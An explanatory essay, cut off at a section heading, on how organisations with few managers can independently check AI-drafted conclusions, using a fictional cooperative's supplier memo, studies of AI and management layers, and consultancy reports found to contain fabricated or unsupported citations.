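# Independent review of high-impact AI-supported decisions in flat organisations

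## AI-supported decisions in organisations with few managers

Independent review is an internal check on conclusions that an AI system helped to draft. Before the organisation acts on such a conclusion, someone who had no part in the work examines whether the evidence supports it. Any organisation may want this check, but those with few managers have a particular reason to arrange it, because it isn't already part of anyone's job.

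A fictional cooperative of sixty people packs and sells dried food and has no managers. One member volunteers to find a new packaging supplier. She gives an AI system four bids and two years of order records, and receives a nine-page analysis that ranks the bids, estimates that the best one would save 11%, and describes that bidder as reliable. She shows the summary to a colleague in the warehouse and another who keeps the accounts. Both are happy with it, and she signs a three-year contract. Every step follows rules that real organisations have written for themselves. Her colleagues consider whether the plan would suit them, but nobody checks whether the 11% follows from the order records or whether anything in the bids shows that the supplier is reliable.

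### Terms

A flat organisation has few or no layers of managers, and its teams or individuals make most decisions themselves. A cooperative is a pure case, and a company that has cut two of its six layers is a partial one. Such a company has the same difficulty with review wherever a departed manager used to read work before it went out.

An AI-supported decision is one that a person or group makes while relying materially on an AI system's analysis, summary or recommendation. The cooperative's choice of supplier counts, even though a member signed the contract, because the AI's ranking had largely settled the choice. Using AI only to spell-check the contract would not count. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Taejin Park of the Bank for International Settlements draws on an older distinction in economics between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to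 whoever controls the information (Park, 2026). A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while people keep formal authority. Decision support then starts to work as "delegated judgement".

She is still the decision owner, the named person who makes a decision and answers for it. Her decision is also probably a high-impact one, meaning that an error would seriously harm people, money, rights or the organisation, or would be hard to reverse. As far as anyone in the cooperative knows, "reliable" is an unsupported conclusion, meaning that the evidence offered for it does not justify it. Even if the supplier delivers on time for three years, the conclusion was unsupported when she signed.

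In internal assurance, people inside the organisation check work they did not produce, so that others can rely on it. They report whether the work is sound and leave the decision with its owner. People easily confuse assurance with approval. Someone who approves a decision shares responsibility for it, and may approve it for reasons that have little to do with the evidence, such as the budget allowing it or the owner having a good record.

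Testing an AI model is separate from reviewing a decision it supported. A test measures performance over many tasks, and a system with excellent scores can still misread one column of a spreadsheet. Asking the same system to reconsider doesn't help much either. Park gave models 20 business scenarios with two options each and tried to move their recommendations by changing the context. Park also compared Meta's Llama before and after alignment training, the stage in which a vendor tunes a model towards values such as safety and honesty. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the context gave a legitimate reason to, and leading commercial models were at least comparably rigid. These were constructed scenarios about conflicting priorities, so the finding applies more to a choice between price and working conditions than to arithmetic. But if a system recommends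 the same bid when asked again, the vendor's training may be the reason, rather than the content of the bids.

External auditors usually examine accounts or controls after the event, for the benefit of shareholders, lenders or regulators. The internal assurance discussed here takes place before anyone acts, and colleagues rely on it.

### How flat organisations decide

Many organisations without a chain of command use some version of the advice process, which Dennis Bakke introduced at the power company AES. Anyone may make any decision after seeking advice from everyone it will meaningfully affect and from people with relevant expertise. Reinventing Organizations Wiki's *Decision Making*, a guide to self-managed organisations, describes the usual sequence. Someone notices a problem or an opportunity and may sound out a few colleagues. That person then makes a proposal, asks for advice, decides,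 and informs those who gave the advice. Bigger decisions require advice from more people, and small ones may require none. The decision-maker has to take the advice into account, and people who ignore that duty can lose their jobs. But the advice is not binding. No colleague, however senior, can tell the decision-maker what to decide, and "there is no power to block". Responsibility stays with the decision-maker, as Equal Experts' *What is the Advice Process?* also stresses. At Equal Experts, a network of software consultants, the person who seeks the advice owns the decision and is accountable for the outcome.

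The advice process is a useful check on an AI-drafted conclusion because it puts the plan in front of people who know the subject before anything happens. An accountant may well spot a bad number if she reads the right page, but the owner chooses the experts and hands them the material. If everyone consulted reads the same AI summary, the consultation adds opinions but no evidence. The wiki also describes an outlook that conflicts with careful review. The organisation adopts a workable solution as soon as it has one, even if somebody thinks more analysis would produce a better one, because it can revisit the decision at any time. That is sensible for decisions that really can be revisited, but not for a three-year contract.

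In consent decision-making, a proposal passes unless someone gives a reasoned objection. Members may dislike a proposal and still let it pass if they have no good argument against trying it. Sociocracy 3.0's *Consent Decision-Making*, part of a published collection of methods for self-governing teams, sets out the meeting step by step. Members first agree that the problem is real and theirs to solve. The proposer presents the proposal, the others ask questions to understand it, and each gives a brief reaction. The facilitator then asks for possible objections. The group tests them one at a time, amends the proposal where an objection holds, and repeats the round until none remains. A proposal need only be good enough for now and safe enough to try, a standard that agile.coop's *A short guide to consent-based decision making* repeats for its own members.

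In sociocracy, any member can stop a decision, unlike in the advice process, but the burden of proof falls on the objector. Sociocracy For All's *Integrating objections in sociocracy* defines an objection as having reasons to assume that the decision will harm the group's ability to achieve its aim. Sociocracy 3.0 separates objections from concerns, which are assumptions that nobody can yet back with reasoning or enough evidence. A concern does not delay a proposal, and the group hears it, or just records it, after the proposal has passed.

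A member of the cooperative might doubt the 11% because no one has offered evidence for it, even though she has no evidence that it is wrong. A strict facilitator would log this as a concern and move on. A more careful one could let it stand as an objection, because the rules also admit arguments that leaving the proposal unchanged could lead to bad consequences and is a risk the group does not want to take. So consent can catch an unsupported conclusion, but only in a group that already treats missing evidence as a risk. The procedure works against that habit by telling participants to avoid asking "why" during the round of questions, when "why 11%?" is about the most useful question anyone could ask.

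### What managers checked without being asked

Corporate Rebels, a site about alternative ways of running workplaces, describes the case of Vi, who worked for a charity whose shelters were full in September 2016. He had a place in mind for a new shelter. Not long before, he would have had to convince his manager, go with her to the chief executive, and then consult the founder. But the chief executive had left, the manager was on extended leave and the founder was abroad raising money. Vi used the advice process instead, partly because it needed no managers.

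The old route was slow, but three managers would have read the proposal as part of their jobs before the charity committed itself, so nobody had to commission a review. They would have remembered earlier shelters and what went wrong with them. Any of them could also have delayed the proposal for a week, with or without a reason.

Economists who model hierarchies describe similar functions. *Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) groups the theories into families. In one, managers monitor subordinates and keep their work in line with the firm's aims, which is roughly the second reading. In another, managers solve the rare and difficult problems that the people below pass up to them. *Firm hierarchy and emerging technologies* (Pieri, Tariq and Vatiero, 2026) illustrates this with a remark Alfred Sloan made in 1924 about running General Motors: "I work fairly hard, but it is on exceptions".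 Someone who handles exceptions for ten teams may see the same mistake ten times, while each team sees it once. The memory comes from this repetition, and it lasts longer if people stay. Ewens and Giroud find that firms with more layers have longer employee tenure and promote more from within. The theory offers no similar support for the power to delay, and usually treats slow decisions as a disadvantage of hierarchy.

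Among US public firms of similar size, in the same industry and year, those with more layers of management have less volatile share prices and operating assets. Ewens and Giroud consider this consistent with the view that managers solve problems. They also warn that the comparison is correlational, and steadier firms may simply be able to afford more managers. In a revised version, they add that flatter firms came through the Covid-19 shock better, which they attribute to agility. None of this isolates the effect of managers catching bad analyses. Managers were never ideal for that task, since many had a stake in the projects they were reading about.

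### Whether AI makes firms flatter

If AI adoption also reduces the number of managers, firms lose these unasked-for checks at about the time they start to need them more. The best-known evidence for this comes from the same paper by Ewens and Giroud. Companies seldom publish their organisation charts, so they inferred them from the online résumés of 7 million employees at more than 3,100 US public firms between 2016 and 2023. If people often moved from job A to job B but seldom back, they ranked B above A. They grouped jobs into one layer if people moved sideways between them. They then tested whether a firm lost layers as it adopted AI, which they measured by how many of its job advertisements listed AI skills.

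The number of layers did fall, but the result is weaker than its frequent citation suggests. The AI test covers 1,491 firms, fewer than half of the full sample, and Ewens and Giroud themselves call the tests under-powered. The link is significant only at the 10% level, meaning that if there were no link, one this strong would still turn up by chance up to one time in ten. The link is also small: if the share of AI advertisements runs from zero to one, as it appears to, a rise of one percentage point goes with about 0.6% fewer layers, or less than a tenth of one layer in a firm with eleven. The revised version, with 3,454 firms and 18.1 million employees, still reports flattening after AI adoption. It also puts the average firm at six layers, compared with ten in the earlier version, which shows how much the count depends on the method.

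An earlier study, *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2022), found a similar pattern in US public firms outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018. It counted AI workers from résumés and compared the change in their share with the change in each firm's structure. A one-standard-deviation rise in the share of AI workers was associated with a 1.6% increase in the share of junior employees, a 0.8% decrease in middle management and a 0.7% decrease in senior management. The finding remains in the version accepted for publication in 2025.

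Neither study establishes causation. Both compare firms with themselves over time, which removes fixed differences between firms, and Babina and colleagues found that a firm's initial hierarchy did not predict how much it later invested in AI. That counts against the idea that flat firms are simply more inclined to invest in AI, but a new chief executive who wants both AI and fewer managers could still explain the pattern. Hiring AI specialists also indicates that a firm is building AI systems, and is a poor guide to whether its purchasing team uses one to draft analyses. The earlier study ends before such drafting was common, and the later one ends soon after it began.

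Other technology has been associated with the opposite change. Pieri and colleagues studied Italian firms from 2014 to 2021 and found that those investing in technologies such as cloud computing, big-data analysis and connected devices, which are not AI as such, added layers, mostly of middle and higher managers, and gave each supervisor fewer people to oversee. They suggest that new tools take time to learn, and that supervisors who are learning cannot oversee large teams. By contrast, *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* reports that American firms that adopted online collaboration tools, also not AI, went on to hire fewer managers per non-manager. Different tools seem to affect hierarchies differently, and different uses of AI probably do too.

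More recent survey evidence is much less precise. Fortune (2026) cites a Korn Ferry survey of 15,000 professionals in which around 41% said their companies had trimmed management layers in the past year. The figure is based on what employees noticed and does not show why companies made the cuts.

The theoretical work is more interesting on what happens to checking. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, supposes that each worker takes up a fraction *c* of a manager's time, and that AI shrinks only part of it:

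*c* = *f* + (*c*₀ − *f*) / (1 + *γK*)

Here *c*₀ is the fraction of a manager's time each worker takes without AI, *K* is the amount of AI, *γ* is how well it works, and *f* is a floor. The floor represents consequential decisions that still need a person, such as an editor's decision to run a contested story. A manager can coordinate at most 1/*c* people, and this limit approaches 1/*f* as the amount of AI increases. The number of layers a firm needs is the logarithm of its workforce divided by the logarithm of the number of people each manager can coordinate, rounded up. In an invented example, a firm has sixty workers who each take an eighth of a manager's time, so a manager can handle eight people and the firm needs two layers. If the floor is a twentieth, a manager with enough AI can handle almost twenty people, but the firm still needs two layers. It can have a single layer only if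 the floor is below a sixtieth.

Farach assumes the floor rather than measuring it, so firms cannot use the model to decide how many managers to keep. The model is useful because it separates routine coordination from the attention that hard decisions need, which reorganisations tend to lump together. AI may take over scheduling, status reports and passing on information without reducing the attention that hard decisions need. If the managers go anyway, those decisions will get that attention only if colleagues provide it.

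Two other models reach compatible results. In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), each expert supervises fewer people at first as AI improves, and more only later. In several versions of the model, less skilled entry-level workers pass more tasks up to the experts in the early stage, so a firm that flattens in advance risks bottlenecks in exception handling and quality control. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) shows that AI makes a shallower hierarchy cheapest if removing each surplus layer doesn't raise the firm's costs, including the risk of errors. A firm that never recorded the problems its middle managers caught can easily appear to meet this condition, because it will put the cost of losing those managers at zero.

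### Hierarchy that stays behind

Flat organisations still have informal ranks. Founders, long-serving members and acknowledged experts have influence that no organisation chart records, and the written rules often reflect it. AES, with 40,000 employees, kept remnants of a hierarchy. Anyone could start the advice process, but they had to consult certain colleagues, who might include their superiors or the board. According to the Corporate Rebels account of Bakke's rules, a leader picks the decision-maker when it is unclear who should decide, which gives the leader considerable power because the decision-maker cannot be overruled. The Reinventing Organizations Wiki lists several ways the advice process goes wrong, including a decision-maker doing whatever a highly respected person said.

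Decision-making procedures can also create hierarchy. *Decision-Making in Practice*, a cooperative's guide to its own methods, rejects any rigid form of decision-making because it can give power to the people who know the process best and silence those who know it less well. AI tools could have the same effect if nobody questions the analyses of the member who is best at using them, though this is a guess by analogy.

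All of this comes from practitioners describing their own rules and worries. It is good evidence that informal hierarchy exists in such organisations, but weak evidence of how common or strong it is. Informal hierarchy can help or hinder checking. A respected, long-serving colleague may read the supplier analysis and remember that a previous supplier described as reliable turned out not to be. But she has no duty to read it, and if she doesn't, nobody will know that the check was missed. If she recommended the supplier herself, the others may find it hard to ask where the 11% came from.

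### Three checks to put in their place

An independent reviewer, sometimes called an assurance intermediary, is a person with no stake in the outcome who examines the evidence for a decision before anyone acts on it. The reviewer may also have the power to delay the decision for a fixed time. A tier is a class of decisions that receive the same depth of review. For example, an order for pens goes straight through, but a three-year contract is reviewed first. A red-team check is an assigned attempt to show that a conclusion is wrong or unsupported. The assignment rotates so that nobody becomes the permanent critic or, in effect, a manager.

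The combination of independent review and self-management has no settled name or standard, so an organisation that wants it has to assemble it from existing practices. It can take from audit the rule that people should not check their own work, from banks' reviews of financial models the practice of examining more closely where more is at stake, from safety work the deliberate search for failure, and from self-management the principle that the decision stays with its owner. The first three developed in organisations with a chain of command, and it is not clear that they work as well without one. An internal auditor whom a manager ignores can usually go to the board, but a reviewer in the cooperative has no one to turn to except the decision owner who ignored them.

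## When an AI conclusion is unsupported

The cooperative's analysis could be right about its supplier and still be unsupported, because support depends on the evidence offered for a claim. Evidence is relevant if it makes the claim more likely, but it justifies the claim only if it makes it about as likely as the wording implies. For example, two good references that raise the chance of punctual delivery from 50% to 60% are useful, but they don't justify a memo's flat statement that the bidder delivers on time.

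### Five kinds of failure

An AI conclusion may cite a source that does not exist. In July 2025 the consultancy Deloitte gave the Australian government a report that attributed two books to the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford. According to a journalist's enquiry later released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, she confirmed that neither book existed, though she had written blog posts with similar titles. Invented references often resemble real work. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill) describes how the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned that a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published.

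A cited source may exist but not contain the claim. *Chasing the Hallucinations*, by GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and checking citations, examines a KPMG report on companies' use of AI agents. KPMG's report described the Austrian electricity company Verbund as using AI agents for real-time analysis. The closest match GPTZero found for the footnote was a press release about Verbund's investment in a Swedish start-up, which did not mention AI agents. Another footnote, about the telecoms company KPN, led to a page on which the "agents" were human staff.

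An inference can be wrong even when the facts behind it are right. In November 2026 GPTZero reported 31 citations that it classed as AI hallucinations in three papers linked to the consultancy Accenture. Anyone can check that a title or date is wrong, but attributing the mistake to AI is an inference, and the mistake could also have other causes. Tech Times' *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) quotes Toby Murray, who was reviewing papers for a computer security conference, pointing out that ordinary citation generators such as Google Scholar make mistakes too.

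The writer, human or AI, may leave out contrary evidence. KPMG's report cited "KPMG research" for the claim that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority. The firm's survey of chief executives, published the same month, gave 71%. The figures may both be right, because the survey's wording, as GPTZero quotes it, is "a top investment priority", which is easier to agree with. But someone who saw only the 55% figure would not know there was a discrepancy to explain.

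Finally, the wording may overstate the certainty. For example, the Tech Times headline refers to 31 fake citations in one report, but the reporter explains in the article that the 31 are spread over three papers, that GPTZero's definition also covers real publications with wrong details, and that nobody should describe them as 31 proven nonexistent studies.

### Three hard cases

A conclusion can be true even though its sources are invented. After the Australian errors came out, a critic quoted in *Deloitte AI report* (2025) said, "You cannot trust the recommendations". A spokesman for the department replied that the substance of the review was unchanged. Both were talking about the whole report, but support has to be checked separately for each recommendation. A reviewer can do this by removing the invented book and seeing what evidence remains. A recommendation based on tests of the department's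 computer system is still supported, but one that relied on the book alone is not, even if some real book makes the same argument. Someone can repair it by finding and reading that real book, but looking for any citation that fits a finished sentence is how these errors begin. An invented source is also evidence of a flawed process, because nobody opened it and perhaps nobody opened the others.

Outdated data can still support a conclusion about the past. GPTZero judged that the figures for the medical booking service Doctolib in a KPMG report published in October 2025 seemed to date from 2022. Those figures would support a claim about how many users the service had in 2022. Stating the number without the date assumes that nothing important has changed since, and the source gives no evidence for that. This is best treated as a failed inference, and how much it matters depends on how quickly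 the thing being measured changes. A two-year-old figure for a warehouse's floor area is fine, but a two-year-old freight price probably isn't.

Evidence can support a forecast, although no source can settle it. Suppose a supplier delivered 46 of its last 50 orders on time to customers much like the cooperative. That record justifies saying "about nine in ten will be on time if conditions stay the same", but not "will deliver on time". At 92% per delivery, the chance of all 24 deliveries being on time is about 14%, assuming that one late delivery does not make another more likely. Reviewing a forecast therefore means checking which past cases it uses, how similar they are, and whether the stated confidence matches them. If the memo gives no basis for the forecast, it is unsupported.

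### Tracing a memo

To trace a conclusion is to follow each claim it depends on back to its evidence. Suppose a colleague had done this with the cooperative's supplier analysis before the contract went out. The summary page recommends one bidder on four grounds:

1. Changing supplier will save 11% on pouches (bids and order records).
2. The bidder delivers 98% of orders on time (its bid, page 6).
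3. Its film keeps dried fruit fresh for twelve months (a 2024 laboratory report).
4. The cooperative's past orders from this bidder arrived complete and undamaged (order records).

The colleague starts by listing the claims on which the decision depends. Most of the dozens of statements in the nine pages could be wrong without changing the decision, so for each one she asks whether the owner would choose differently if it were false. She also splits up compound claims. For example, "reliable" means both punctual delivery and undamaged goods, which need different evidence.

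The reviewer then attaches a specific passage, row or calculation to each claim as evidence. "Order records" is too broad, because it covers two years of rows. If she cannot find which rows the claim uses, she writes that down, because a claim with no identifiable evidence fails without further checking.

Next she opens the sources, since an AI system's summary of a source cannot confirm that system's own claim about it. Page 6 of the bid gives 98% as a target and contains no delivery record, so the second claim misreports a real source. The laboratory has no report with the cited number and has never tested this film. The third claim therefore has no source, although the fruit may well keep for twelve months.

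When a source repeats someone else's finding, the tracer has to follow the finding back to whoever did the work. Trade publications and a major Czech newspaper repeated claims from the KPMG report, and GPTZero showed ChatGPT-5.5 Thinking and Gemini 3.5 Thinking citing the report too. A memo that cited the newspaper for one of these claims would have a real source that contained it, so opening that source would not be enough to check the claim.

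The fourth step is to test the inference by supposing that every source is right and asking whether the claim follows. The cooperative now pays 10 cents a pouch, delivery included, and the bidder asks 8.9 cents, which is indeed 11% less. But the bidder also charges €180 per delivery. The cooperative's storeroom is small, so it takes its 240,000 pouches a year in 24 deliveries:

current cost: 240,000 × €0.10 = €24,000

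new cost: 240,000 × €0.089 + 24 × €180 = €25,680

The change would increase the cost by 7%. Every number in the memo was correct, but the saving does not follow from them. If the cooperative could find room for the pouches, twelve larger deliveries would bring the new cost to €23,520, a saving of 2%.

After that she looks for contrary evidence, first in the material that the AI system had and then outside it. The order records show two past orders from the bidder that were complete and undamaged, and a third that the cooperative sent back because the seams had split. The analysis missed the third order because the bidder was then trading under another name, which a colleague in the warehouse remembers. This search can never be complete, so she notes where she looked and when she stopped.

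The last step is to record what remains unverified and reword each claim to fit its evidence. The claims on the summary page would now be that the change costs 7% more with the present deliveries, that the bidder has a 98% target but has shown no delivery record, that nobody has tested the shelf life, and that the cooperative returned one of its three past orders. The owner may still choose this bidder, perhaps because the other three are worse. Even if the arithmetic had been correct, "will save 11%" would have overstated the certainty, because the saving over a three-year contract depends on how many pouches the cooperative needs.

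### What software can find

Software is most useful for detecting citations to sources that don't exist. GPTZero's tool searches the open web and academic databases for each cited work. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the company had found fabricated citations in at least 53 papers accepted after peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. An automatic search can therefore catch fabricated citations that expert reviewers miss, probably because reviewers seldom look up references.

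GPTZero's figures for its own accuracy need some care. The company states that its tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations, but concedes that the false positive rate is higher because the tool flags anything it cannot verify online. If 20 of 1,000 citations were fabricated and the tool wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine ones, a rate assumed here for illustration, it would flag all or nearly all of the fabrications and 49 genuine citations. About seven in ten flags would then be false alarms, and a person would have to separate them from the real fabrications. The tool would be little help with the cooperative's order records, which are not online.

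A correct reference is little evidence that the source supports the claim. GPTZero checked the two separately in the KPMG report. Five of the 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources, but only one of those five fully supported its claim, although one of the other four may have been a misplaced footnote. Of the 16 citations that GPTZero classed as hallucinated, six supported their claims once the investigators had found the page the writer seemed to mean. An organisation that checked only whether the cited sources existed would have rejected six supported claims and accepted four that lacked full support.

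Software can help find the other failures. It can recalculate a spreadsheet, pick out old dates, and search a folder for a supplier's name. A second AI system can compare a claim with a passage, though it also makes errors. *Detecting AI Mistakes Before They Reach the Client*, a student project by Rossignol and Luo at MIT with the consultancy McKinsey, pairs automatic detection with human review. But it usually takes a person who knows the subject to spot failed inferences, omitted evidence and misplaced confidence. The delivery charge mattered only because the storeroom was small, and the returned order came to light only because someone remembered an old company name.

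### How often it happens

Raconteur, a business magazine, cites a study in *The Lancet* that found fabricated references in 56.9 of every 10,000 biomedical papers by early 2026, twelve times the rate in 2023. It also cites a finding that 2% of citations in papers on the Social Science Research Network, an online repository, are hallucinated. The two figures are not comparable because the first is a share of papers and the second a share of citations. Both figures cover only invented references, so they exclude cases where a real source does not support the claim.

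The KPMG report gives a rough figure for that failure. GPTZero could match 33 of the report's 45 citations to a likely source. Of those 33 sources, 12 supported the claim, seven partly supported it and 14 (42%) did not support it. The pattern of errors led the investigators to suspect that an AI research tool had found the examples, but they could not identify the tool or the model. They had chosen the report because its citations looked suspicious, so 42% is far too high to expect of an ordinary AI-drafted document.

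All these figures describe finished documents, after people had chosen what to keep, so they do not show how often a given research tool makes an unsupported statement. To measure that, someone has to put a fixed set of questions to a named version of a model and check every source it cites. The result would apply only to that version and that kind of question. An organisation can get a more useful number by checking the claims in a random sample of its own AI-drafted memos against their sources, and repeating the check when it changes tools.

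### The consultancy reports

From August 2025 to November 2026, outsiders found unsupported claims in work published by several large consultancies. These firms have managers, internal policies and quality procedures, so they are a useful comparison for an organisation that has few of these.

Deloitte Australia's report was itself an "independent assurance review" of the computer system that applies penalties to welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book, attributed to a colleague, that he knew did not exist. GPTZero later counted 19 hallucinations among 141 citations. The report cited one real article under a false title. According to the journalist who raised the errors, Deloitte had used that article to justify a design principle, although its author argued against excessive conditions on welfare. The report also included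 a fabricated quotation attributed to a court judgment.

Deloitte's explanation for the errors changed, according to letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released. Deloitte staff first apologised for poorly transcribed citations. In September 2025 the firm told the finance department that AI tools had summarised a legal case, completed and formatted citations, and probably contributed to the errors. Deloitte's client had agreed to the use of AI for analysing computer code, and complained that nobody had told it AI was the cause. Deloitte also acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

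The firm's Chief Risk Officer then led what the firm called a comprehensive independent review. Deloitte corrected the citations and the case summary, and reported that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. It refunded A$97,587, which the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) put at less than a quarter of the A$440,000 contract. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The second review may also have missed something. The web page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that another corrected version replaced the reviewed one in February 2026, but does not describe the corrections.

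In November 2025 the *Independent*, a Canadian news outlet, found similar faults in a 526-page Deloitte report on health staffing for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) reports that Deloitte used made-up papers in cost-effectiveness analyses and credited real researchers with work they had never done. Deloitte Canada replied that it had used AI selectively to support a small number of citations, which it promised to correct, and stood by its recommendations. Its statement did not mention any review before publication or explain how a cost-effectiveness conclusion could still hold when the paper supporting it did not exist.

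In June 2026, a month after another large firm, EY, withdrew a study with apparently fabricated footnotes, errors came to light in a KPMG report on AI. GPTZero found the errors and the *Financial Times* verified them. According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*, the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed what the report claimed about their use of AI. KPMG removed the report and began to review how it came to be published. It also said that it expects staff to validate content and verify sources, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*. GPTZero suspected, but could not confirm, that no human had double-checked anything in the report.

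The PwC case, in July 2026, is the most instructive for anyone designing a check, because most of the problems were claims that real sources did not support. A later instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found only four invented citations in four reports by PwC Middle East. One report said China had 13 million public charging points for electric cars, but the outlook it cited had 3.58 million. Another claimed that four governments were using a PwC product called Citizen Pulse, and cited sources such as government home pages that never mentioned it. Constantin (2026), in *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop*, notes that the *Financial Times* verified the errors, and that one footnote's web address still carried a ChatGPT tag. TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* reports PwC's response that it has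 quality control processes which it expects everyone to follow, and eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports* adds that the firm was updating a limited number of citations.

In the Accenture case of November 2026, 15 of the 31 flagged citations were in an agriculture report by Accenture and IE University. The other 16 were in two research papers by Accenture staff that were not official publications. The agriculture report claimed that AI had raised the accuracy of detecting a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador to 99.1%, but GPTZero said the cited study was about African cocoa. Accenture told the *Financial Times* that its own later review had found "human error" and no evidence of AI hallucinations. Tech Times reported that the firm declined to explain how it reached that conclusion. For someone relying on the cocoa figure, it makes no difference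 whether a person or a machine made the error. Accenture said it would correct and republish the report, and the university promised stronger safeguards.

GPTZero has a reason to count errors generously and to blame AI for them, because it sells a remedy and ends its investigations by inviting readers to try it. Readers can check its verdicts on individual citations, and the *Financial Times* confirmed errors at KPMG and PwC, so the existence of the errors is much better established than their cause. An academic and a newspaper found the two Deloitte cases without GPTZero.

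The series cannot show how often review fails. According to Development Corporate, a business blog, GPTZero had found six consulting reports with significant problems after scanning more than 3,000, but a scan that starts from suspicious citations will miss a report whose references are real but irrelevant. Published failures also don't show what reviewers caught beforehand. Suppose one firm's reviewers remove nineteen of the twenty unsupported claims in its drafts, while another firm's drafts contain one and nobody reviews them. Both firms publish one unsupported claim, so they look the same to an outsider.

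## What makes a reviewer independent and able to stop a decision

An independent reviewer has to be in a position to look honestly and needs some power to make the owner respond. The colleague who traced the cooperative's supplier memo might have found nothing wrong, despite her skill, if the owner had given her only the summary page or if the two of them had been due to swap roles the following month. Her findings would also have made no difference if the owner had signed the contract that afternoon without reading them.

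### Four parts of independence

A reviewer has no stake in the outcome if she neither gains nor loses from a particular result. Members of a cooperative share its profits, but that stake is mostly harmless. The claimed saving of 11% comes to €2,640 a year, or €44 for each of the sixty members, and they receive it only if the saving is real, so it gives them a reason to want the right answer. But a member who has quarrelled with the present supplier has a reason to want that supplier replaced whether or not the saving is real. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, draws a similar line. It says that the people who check a bank's statistical models should have no stake in whether a model is found valid, and warns that people who use a model are less likely to challenge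 a result that benefits them.

The reviewer should also have no reporting line to the decision owner. Flat organisations have hardly any reporting lines, but colleagues may still set each other's pay, pick each other for projects or vote on whether a temporary member stays. Independence therefore depends on what the owner could do to the reviewer after an unwelcome report. The Federal Reserve and OCC said that separate reporting lines could support independence, but that banks should judge it by actions and outcomes.

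A reviewer with her own access to the evidence can open the order records, the four bids and the owner's exchange with the AI system without asking the owner for them. An owner who selects the documents also limits what the review can find, even without meaning to. The files and instructions the owner gave the AI system are also evidence, because they show what information it was not given.

Finally, she should use a method of checking different enough that it would not automatically repeat an error in the memo. Working out a year's bill from the bidder's terms exposed the delivery charge, which would have stayed hidden if the check had only compared the two prices per pouch again and confirmed the 11%.

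### Three hard cases

Suppose someone at a twelve-person design studio is about to sign a five-year lease because an AI system's comparison of neighbourhoods favoured the location. The only colleague with time to review the comparison is a close friend. The friend has no money at stake, can open every file and can telephone the landlord, but won't enjoy embarrassing the person signing. Friends also want to save each other from bad leases, so the reviewer is more likely to soften the wording than to check carelessly, perhaps writing "perhaps a little optimistic" instead of "unsupported". The studio can reduce this risk by giving the friend questions whose answers anyone can verify, such as whether the rents match the listings, and asking someone else to judge whether the evidence is good enough. Barring friends could leave a team of twelve with no reviewers. If the lease could put the studio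 out of business, it would do better to swap reviews with another small firm.

A peer whose own project the owner will review next month is a worse choice, even if the two barely know each other. She has no interest in the lease, but the owner will soon have power over her, which works like a temporary reporting line. Without discussing it, each can see that a harsh report now may bring a harsh report in four weeks, and that leniency does neither of them any visible harm. Declaring the conflict doesn't remove it, so the studio should change one of the two reviewers. Auditors have a similar rule about past work. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that staff who move into audit from a technical team may end up auditing controls they recently helped to design, unless the company imposes a cooling-off period.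 Reviewers need a similar gap between reviewing an owner's decision and having that owner review their own work.

In the third case, the reviewer has no ties to the owner but fails on method, because she checks the memo by asking the same AI model whether it is right. The model will work from the same bids, still without the bidder's old trading name, and may well miss the delivery charge again. A model from another vendor is somewhat better, but it works from the same folder and may have been trained on much the same text. The reviewer can still use AI for work that she then confirms in another way. For example, she can have it find the pages that mention delivery and then read them herself, though she still has to look for any it missed. A useful test for any check is whether its result would have been different if the memo were wrong.

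### The three lines model

Large companies commonly organise such checks with the three lines model. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes the version published by the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international association. The first line provides the organisation's products and services and is responsible for managing the risks of that work. The second line consists of specialists, for example in compliance or security, who support, monitor and challenge the first line. The third line consists of internal auditors, who take no part in operations and report to the board of directors rather than to the executives.

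Internal auditors report to the board because its outside members work part-time and rely on the executives for information, and executives may tell them only what they want to hear. In Schuett's account, the chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far it can trust that assessment. By that distinction, the Chief Risk Officer who led Deloitte's "independent" review of its Australian report held a post that is normally in the second line (risk management), not in internal audit.

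Most listed companies have adopted the model, according to Schuett, though it has critics. More assurance isn't always better, because a board that receives separate reports from several groups of checkers can develop "assurance fatigue" and still miss a risk that none of them covered.

In the cooperative, every decision owner belongs to the first line, and the member who keeps the accounts already does some second-line work. The third line is harder to copy because it needs somebody to report to. A members' meeting or an elected committee can take the board's place if it agrees in advance to read what the reviewer sends. The reviewer examines one decision before anyone acts on it, while an internal auditor mostly examines whether the organisation's checks work in general. She challenges people, as the second line does, but needs to be as independent of them as the third line is. Somebody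 else should occasionally check whether she is doing her job well.

### Effective challenge in banks

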